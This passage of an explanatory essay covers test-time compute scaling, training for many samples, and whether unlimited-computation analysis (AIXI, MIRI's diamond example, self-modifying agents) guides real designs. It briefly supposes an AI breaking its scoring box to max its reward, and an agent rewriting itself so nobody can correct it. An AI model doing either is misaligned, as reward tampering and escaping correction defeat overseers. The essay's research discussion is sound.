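It therefore makes sense to favour DeepSeek-R1's shorter answers, and to favour Qwen3-32B's short answers on easy questions and its long answers on hard ones. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how developers trained the models to reason. The table doesn't prove that long reasoning causes mistakes, because a model whose reasoning has already gone wrong may write more before it stops.

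Beam search was the clearest case of extra computation lowering accuracy. For DeepSeek-R1 and another reasoning model, accuracy dropped sharply when the search kept more than two partial answers, and no group of models gained from a wider search. A likely reason is that beam search looks for probable text, which isn't always correct. As with deeper search in games, a user can avoid the loss by not widening the search. When Agarwal and colleagues chose the best strategy for each amount of computation, accuracy rose as the amount increased.

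At much larger budgets, both repeated sampling and repeated revision tend to stop improving results. Repeated sampling soon solves the questions that are easy for the model, and each further question may take far more tries than the last. Revision can in principle reach ideas that the model would almost never produce on a first attempt. But Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, found that it often gets stuck. Across 27 combinations of model, method and question set, an average of 53.8% of runs had settled by the fourth round on a small group of similar answers that later rounds rarely left. Some of these answers were right, so getting stuck isn't always harmful.

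Switching between two different models reduced the share of runs that got stuck by 21.2 percentage points. It also raised the share of questions for which a run found a correct answer by 3.3 percentage points over repeated sampling with the same computation. This second gain is modest, and finding a correct answer at some point in a run is easier than choosing it at the end. Still, it suggests that the best strategy for a very large computing budget may use several different models, even though a user with time for only a few tries would have little reason to switch between them.

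### Training a model for many tries

Plans for how a model will answer can also change how developers should train it, much as in Jones's board-game experiments. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter leaves out the compute needed to run the model. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) adds a second limit, on that compute. A model with N parameters that produces k samples uses about 2Nk FLOPs per token position, so a smaller model can produce more samples with the same compute.

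One study compared models that had each used 2.56 × 10^19 FLOPs in training. With a limit of 2 × 10^9 FLOPs for answering, a model with 901 million parameters gets one try and a model with 37 million gets 27. The small model was trained on about 115 billion tokens, over 3,000 per parameter. On a set of simple reasoning questions, at least one of the small model's answers was right 57.9% of the time, compared with 18.4% for the best model trained by the usual rule. Small models with long training also did better on the other seven tasks, and kept their advantage after further training on three of them.

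The comparison gives credit if any sample is correct, which assumes a perfect checker, so the result is most useful for work such as programming, where a computer can test the answers. The models were also tiny by current standards, and on some tasks even the best ones were right less than 2% of the time. Developers already train some models for longer than the usual rule suggests, to make them cheaper to run. For example, the smallest version of Llama 2 has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, or about 286 per parameter.

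### Do models choose their own strategy?

A model that writes out its reasoning can also change its method without being told to. In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) gave DeepSeek and Qwen models puzzles with 3 to 16 switches, two of which determined whether a light came on. Each puzzle listed several trials, with the position of every switch and the result. A solver can test each pair of switches against all the trials, or go through the trials one by one and cross off the pairs that don't fit.

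With three switches there are only three pairs, and the models usually tested them one at a time. As the number of switches rose towards 16, which gives 120 pairs, they increasingly used elimination. But when the light came on only if exactly one of the two switches was on, the DeepSeek models used elimination less often, and the Qwen models hardly used it.

That exception makes sense, because elimination is slow on such puzzles. Suppose 8 of the 16 switches are on and the light comes on. If the light needs both of its switches on, only 28 of the 120 possible pairs remain, but if it needs exactly one of the two on, 64 remain.

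Hu and colleagues conclude that the models balance benefits against effort, as resource-rational analysis proposes for people, although nobody had rewarded the models for saving effort. The pattern could also arise if the models learned from their training text how people usually solve small and large puzzles. The exact percentages are uncertain because another language model sorted the answers by strategy, and it agreed with human labels in 86% of a test sample. The experiment varied the size of the puzzle rather than the computing budget. A more direct test would give the models the same puzzle with different limits on the length of their reasoning and check whether their method changes.

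## Whether the unlimited-computation answer guides the limited one

For a computer without limits, some of the problems above have a short, exact solution, such as exhaustive search for chess or Solomonoff induction for prediction. Researchers disagree about whether such a solution is a good starting point for designing a program for a real computer.

### Poe's mistake about chess machines

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, an automaton that supposedly played chess. He argued, correctly, that a person was hiding inside it. He also argued that no machine could ever play chess. He thought gears could do arithmetic, because each step follows necessarily from the one before, but could not determine a reply in chess, because a player can answer any move in many ways.

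The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky discusses this essay in *unbounded analysis*. Poe's problem was not a lack of computing power. He didn't know what work a chess machine would have to do, and a description of exhaustive search would have shown him, even though nobody could have built a machine to run it. The general argument goes like this:

1. A program that solves a problem on a real computer would also solve it on an unlimited one.
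2. Someone who cannot describe any program that would solve the problem on an unlimited computer therefore cannot describe one for a real computer either.
3. That person is missing an idea about the problem, since more computing power would not help.
4. The idea is easier to find while speed and memory don't matter.

Asking how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power gives researchers a way to catch empty answers. A philosopher might say that a perfect chess program plays the move with the greatest "ideal goodness", and write ideal goodness as a Greek letter. A programmer who tried to code this would get stuck on how to calculate ideal goodness. Yudkowsky thinks people can learn to notice such gaps at a whiteboard by asking whether they could write the program for an impossibly large computer.

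The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, applies the test to AI. In its example, a box displays pictures and questions about them, then scores the answers. A computer the size of Jupiter could learn to answer well by brute force, using a limited version of AIXI. The box has to be indestructible, because otherwise the computer's best plan might be to break it open and set the score to the maximum.

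Now suppose the same computer controls factories and has to make as much diamond as possible. Nothing gives it a score, so it has to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world and count the bonds between them. It also has to keep recognising diamond after it learns that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. MIRI did not know how to write this program for a computer of any size, and concluded that the difficulty was not a shortage of computing power.

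MIRI does not propose running the brute-force programs. Deep Blue never searched the whole tree of chess games, but its designers needed the idea of a game tree.

The argument is weakest in assuming that understanding has to come first. A program that works on a limited computer would also work on an unlimited one, but people can find such a program without knowing why it works. MIRI accepts that researchers could probably have got quite far with neural networks without probability theory, though it thinks they would have had more trouble making the networks reliable. MIRI also cited language as a problem that brute force could solve but that nobody had come close to solving in practice. Developers have since made great progress on it by training transformers on text, which looks nothing like a search through all programs.

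### Removing a constraint to find the hard part

johnswentworth argues that planners should start with whatever is scarce. Someone driving from New York to Los Angeles can think about the roads and ignore petrol stations, which are everywhere, but with an electric car they may have to plan the whole route around charging stations. On this view, researchers should treat computing power and data as plentiful because both are growing quickly, and do the same for the accurate predictions they make possible. The hard parts of a problem are then the ones that would remain with unlimited computing power.

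Whether the unlimited-computation answer guides the limited one depends on how fast the work grows with the size of the problem. Even if computing power kept growing fivefold a year, a brute-force search for a secret string could handle only about 2.3 more bits each year, so computing power would still be scarce for that problem. Judged only by whether an unlimited-computation answer was known, chess had no hard parts left after Shannon's paper, but a program that could beat the world champion was still decades away.

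In a comment on the post, John Maxwell raised a different objection, that some failures appear only with enormous computing power, such as the possible manipulation of Solomonoff induction by simulated civilisations, and that nobody plans to run Solomonoff induction. johnswentworth replied that people with an unlimited computer don't have to use it. If they can avoid the failure simply by using another method, the problem is easy with or without a limit on computing power. A problem is a good candidate for a hard one only if nobody can solve it by any method, even with unlimited computing power.

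The reply is correct, but it makes the test harder to use, because even if AIXI fails at something, some other unlimited procedure might succeed. The reply also holds only for a lone solver. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has two players, removing a limit on memory can make cooperation impossible.

Another commenter, Donald Hobson, gave a further reason to start with the unlimited case. Hobson expects most efficient and comprehensible algorithms to tend towards some simple behaviour as computing power grows without limit. A researcher who finds the infinite version therefore has a good place to start looking for finite ones. The infinite version is also often easier to find. For example, trying every possible setting of a neural network is a simpler idea than the method developers use to train one.

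Even if Hobson is right that good algorithms have simple limits, working backward from a limit to a good algorithm is much harder, because many algorithms can share the same limit. Schoolbook multiplication, Karatsuba's method and the Fourier methods all give the same product, and knowing the product does not help in choosing a method for 300-digit numbers.

### What an unlimited computer makes too easy

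Russell and Subramanian believed but had not proved that designs which eventually compute the ideal answer "may not provide good starting points" for bounded optimality. This went against a tradition begun by John McCarthy, a founder of AI, who thought researchers should first make programs capable of the right answer in principle and worry about speed later. Russell and Subramanian suspected that researchers might never have taken this path if they had known from the start how hard many of the field's problems were.

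They also agree with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who concluded from the way a philosophy department chooses its PhD students that the best procedure for such a decision may be neither elegant nor illuminating. If so, designers are unlikely to find it by simplifying an elegant one.

A commenter on *Paradigms for computation*, an essay about how theories of computing have misled people about AI, makes the stronger claim that any problem is trivial without limits on computation, so everything difficult about explaining human thought must come from those limits. In the essay's own example, no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. But for programs of any one length, some electronic circuit gives all the right answers, because it contains a table of them. Knowing that this circuit exists doesn't help anyone find the answers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson likewise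 argues that how efficiently something can be computed matters to philosophy as well as in practice.

This criticism is largely fair when applied to AIXI. AIXI considers every possible explanation, so it never has to decide which ones deserve attention, what to remember or when to stop thinking. A limited agent has to decide all of these. But the criticism is too broad, because a programmer with unlimited computing power would still have to work out how to recognise diamond.

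Yudkowsky also describes several ways unbounded analysis can go wrong. Nobody can run the code, so mistakes that a test would expose may survive for years. Researchers may also simplify away the part they wanted to understand. For example, an agent with unlimited computing power might decide whether to trust a successor it builds by simulating it exactly. But an agent has to be larger than anything it simulates exactly, so this only works for successors weaker than the agent. Yudkowsky suggests turning such objections into new requirements. In this case, the agent must be able to trust a successor whose exact actions it can't predict.

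A researcher can also hide the difficulty in a term that nobody knows how to calculate. AIXI treats itself as separate from the world, so it cannot understand that dropping an anvil on its own hardware would be bad for it. Someone could try to fix this by adding a term for the expected utility of everything that alters or destroys the agent. Unless they say how to calculate that term, they no longer have a program, even for an unlimited computer. Yudkowsky considers a paper that was very easy to write a warning sign of both mistakes.

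### Getting closer in value but not in design

As a computer gets faster, the score of its best program may approach the ideal score without the program coming to resemble the ideal procedure, as a small example shows.

Suppose a repair shop sees infinitely many kinds of fault, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Fault i occurs with probability 1/(i(i + 1)), so half of all jobs are fault 1 and a sixth are fault 2. Each fault has two possible repairs, one of which works. The ideal procedure finds the working repair by simulating the broken machine, which takes 2^i steps for fault i. Suppose also that no program can work out the answer faster or store the answers in less than one bit each.

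A shop computer with B bits of memory and B steps per job could simulate every fault up to about log₂ B and guess the rest. Or it could store the right repair for the first B faults in a table and guess the rest. The first m faults make up 1 − 1/(m + 1) of all jobs, and half of the guesses are wrong, so either program fails on

1 / (2(m + 1))

of its jobs, where m is the number of faults it can handle.

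| Bits of memory, and steps per job | Faults the simulator handles | Simulator's errors | Faults the table handles | Table's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9 | 1 in 20 | 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 million | 19 | 1 in 40 | 1 million | 1 in 2 million |
| 1 trillion | 39 | 1 in 80 | 1 trillion | 1 in 2 trillion |

The table scores highest at every budget. As the budget grows, its score approaches the ideal 100%, and it chooses the same repair as the ideal procedure for more faults. But it never simulates anything. Simulation could replace 9 of the table's 1,000 entries on the small computer and only 39 of a trillion on the large one, so the best program's method becomes less like the ideal procedure's as its results get closer to the ideal.

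Somebody had to fill in the table, but this didn't require simulating anything, because a mechanic who tries one repair finds out which one works. A shop that started with an empty table and recorded its results would be choosing the right repair about 99.96% of the time after a million jobs.

Most jobs here repeat earlier ones, so a designer who keeps good records will do far better than one who starts with the ideal procedure and cuts it down to fit the computer, as Russell and Subramanian would expect. If every job were a new fault, a table of past jobs would be useless, and a shortened simulation might be the best program available. Chess is more like this, because most positions after the opening are new to the player, and Shannon's search worked well when programmers cut it short and added estimates.

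Yudkowsky's point about advanced programs also fits the example. Early chess programs had odd habits that came from their particular algorithms, while modern ones seem to people to just make good moves. This is evidence that their actions have become more alike, but their algorithms can still differ, since a program that searches and a neural network that doesn't can play the same good move.

For prediction, the difference in design can be proved. *Paradigms for computation* cites a result by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, that no simple program predicts well in general. For any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence, there is a sequence in which every bit is the opposite of what the program predicts. The program is wrong every time, but another program only slightly longer can generate that sequence. A predictor that can learn every sequence generated by a program of up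 to a million bits must therefore be almost a million bits long itself.

Solomonoff induction can learn all of these sequences despite its short description, but only because no program can carry it out. A short program can learn the sequences whose generators run quickly by trying every such generator, as AIXI-tl does, but this takes far too long. According to *Paradigms for computation*, language models avoid this problem by becoming complicated. They become complicated before anyone uses them, as a fairly simple training procedure feeds them an enormous amount of text.

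### Agents that can rewrite themselves

A result about ideal agents can also fail for agents that are almost ideal. In 2016 Tom Everitt and colleagues studied agents that can change their own programs, and proved that this ability does not harm a perfectly rational agent. Such an agent foresees what it would do after each change and judges the outcome by its present goals, so it never makes a change that it expects to set those goals back.

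Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens if the agent makes small mistakes. Their agent earns between 0 and 1 points at each step and values every step at γ times the one before, where γ is less than 1. The most it can expect is 1/(1 − γ) points, or 10 points if γ = 0.9. Its first choice may be worth up to ε less than the best one. They proved that the average loss from step t onward, valued as of step t, can be at most

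min(ε / γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)),

and that some agents come within a factor of γ of this limit.

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the limit starts at 0.01 points and grows tenfold about every 22 steps, so by step 67 the agent may lose all 10 points that it could still have earned. For example, a planner that can look only 66 steps ahead might replace itself with a program that works perfectly for 66 steps and earns nothing afterwards. Measured from the start, this mistake is small, because everything after step 66 is worth at most 10 × 0.9^66, or just under 0.01 points. By step 67, however, the agent is losing everything it could still have earned, and the original planner is no longer there to correct the mistake. An agent that can't rewrite itself, and stays within 0.01 points of the best choice in every situation, never loses more than 0.01 points from any step onward.

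Mistaken knowledge does much less damage. If an agent always makes the choice it judges best but misjudges the value of each step by up to 0.01, it loses at most 0.2 points from any step onward, however late that step comes and whether or not the agent can rewrite itself.

If t is fixed, the worst possible loss falls to zero as ε does, which agrees with the result for perfect agents. But for any ε above zero, the loss can become total if the agent runs for long enough. Making this agent a thousand times more accurate only delays that point from step 67 to step 133. The theorem about perfect agents is therefore a poor guide to a nearly perfect one that runs for a long time.

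The proof makes several strong assumptions:

- The agent can rewrite itself completely at any step, and nobody can correct it.
- Rewriting has no direct effect on the world, and the agent's goals neither reward nor punish it.
- The agent is otherwise separate from its environment.
- Its mistakes are as harmful as the limit ε allows.

Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every such agent would do this badly, and random mistakes might be much less harmful than the worst ones. The result also matters only to a designer who cares about the distant future more than the agent does. If later steps really are worth less, the agent has lost only 0.01 points. But designers may make an agent discount the future only because planning far ahead takes too much computation, and the later losses still matter to them.

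### Theorems about the hardest cases

*10 quick takes about AGI* argues that intractability theorems are little guide to what a person or an AI system can do. It is responding to critics, who sometimes argue that the ideal is useless because computing it is intractable. A typical theorem shows that no fast, exact method works for every instance of a problem as the instances grow, not that any particular instance is hard. A solver may find a pattern in the instance it faces, accept an approximate answer, use randomness, or reach its goal without solving the problem.

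Nearly all computer scientists expect that there is no fast general method for predicting the folded shape of an arbitrary chain of amino acids. Yet DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of many natural proteins well. *A critique of Yudkowsky's protein folding heuristic* explains that living things use only a tiny, highly structured set of chains, which have a few thousand families of shapes and are very unlike the cases that make the general problem hard.

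*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) argues against a proof that machine learning can't feasibly produce human-like intelligence. The proof works for learning an arbitrary function from examples, but human behaviour is not arbitrary. The objection defeats the proof, but it doesn't show that learning human behaviour is easy.

Complexity results are still useful evidence. A commenter on *Complexity no bar to AI* points out that a fast general method for sorting lists is a strong sign that sorting your own list will be easy, and that theorems about approximately solving average cases are better guides than theorems about exactly solving the worst ones. Cryptographers need average cases to be hard, since a cipher is useless if most of its keys are easy to find. *NP-hard problems aren't always hard* notes that cryptographers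 have mostly relied on problems such as factoring, which nobody has shown to be among the hardest in the worst case.

A proof that finding the ideal answer is intractable in general does not establish how often a real program can match that answer. In the repair shop, no computer can simulate every fault, but the smallest computer in the table chooses the ideal repair in more than 99.9% of jobs.

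### Would better hardware need different algorithms?

People who think about future computers disagree about whether much better hardware would change the algorithms behind intelligence. Some think intelligence has a simple common core, and designers would run much the same algorithm on any machine. They cite the past decade of deep learning, in which they think data and computing power mattered far more than the details of a network's design, and point out that any general-purpose computer can run any program. Others think only a few algorithms can scale up on ordinary chips, because heat restricts how engineers build the chips. On this view, reversible computers or superconducting wires, which carry current without resistance, could make quite different algorithms practical.

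The evidence from deep learning is mixed. Most of the design changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested made little difference, which supports the idea of a common core, but the switch to transformers made a larger difference. All of this evidence comes from conventional chips.

Although any computer can run any program, the running times can differ enormously. An ordinary processor core can do a million multiplications in a row, each using the result of the last, in about a millisecond. A graphics chip is no faster at this, but it multiplies large matrices thousands of times as fast as a single core. Shor's algorithm factors large numbers quickly on a quantum computer, but an ordinary computer would take exponentially longer to simulate it by any known method.

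New hardware is most likely to change which algorithm is best if it makes some operations more efficient and not others. Suppose method A needs 10^15 calculations and moves 10^15 pieces of data, while method B needs 10^18 calculations but moves only 10^12 pieces. If moving a piece of data takes as much energy as 100 calculations, A uses about a tenth as much energy as B. If reversible logic then cuts the energy per calculation by a factor of a thousand but moving data takes as much energy as before, B uses about a ninetieth as much as A. Superconducting wires could instead favor A by reducing the energy needed to move data.

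Supporters of a common core would have to show that one design stays best across machines that need very different amounts of time and energy for calculation, memory and communication. They would also have to test it against rivals designed for each machine, since years of work on transformers for graphics chips have given transformers an unfair advantage. Opponents would have to name an algorithm that does some important part of intelligent work, and show that, with the same energy and time, it performs worse than its rivals on conventional chips but better on reversible or superconducting ones. Showing that the new machines run existing algorithms with less energy or time would not be enough.

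The two sides may also mean different things by "algorithm". A short learning rule could be the same on every machine and still produce very different programs, just as a small computer and an unlimited one need different programs to predict the Game of Life. An experiment could train models with the same learning rule under different limits on memory and running time, and check whether the programs they learn work the same way.
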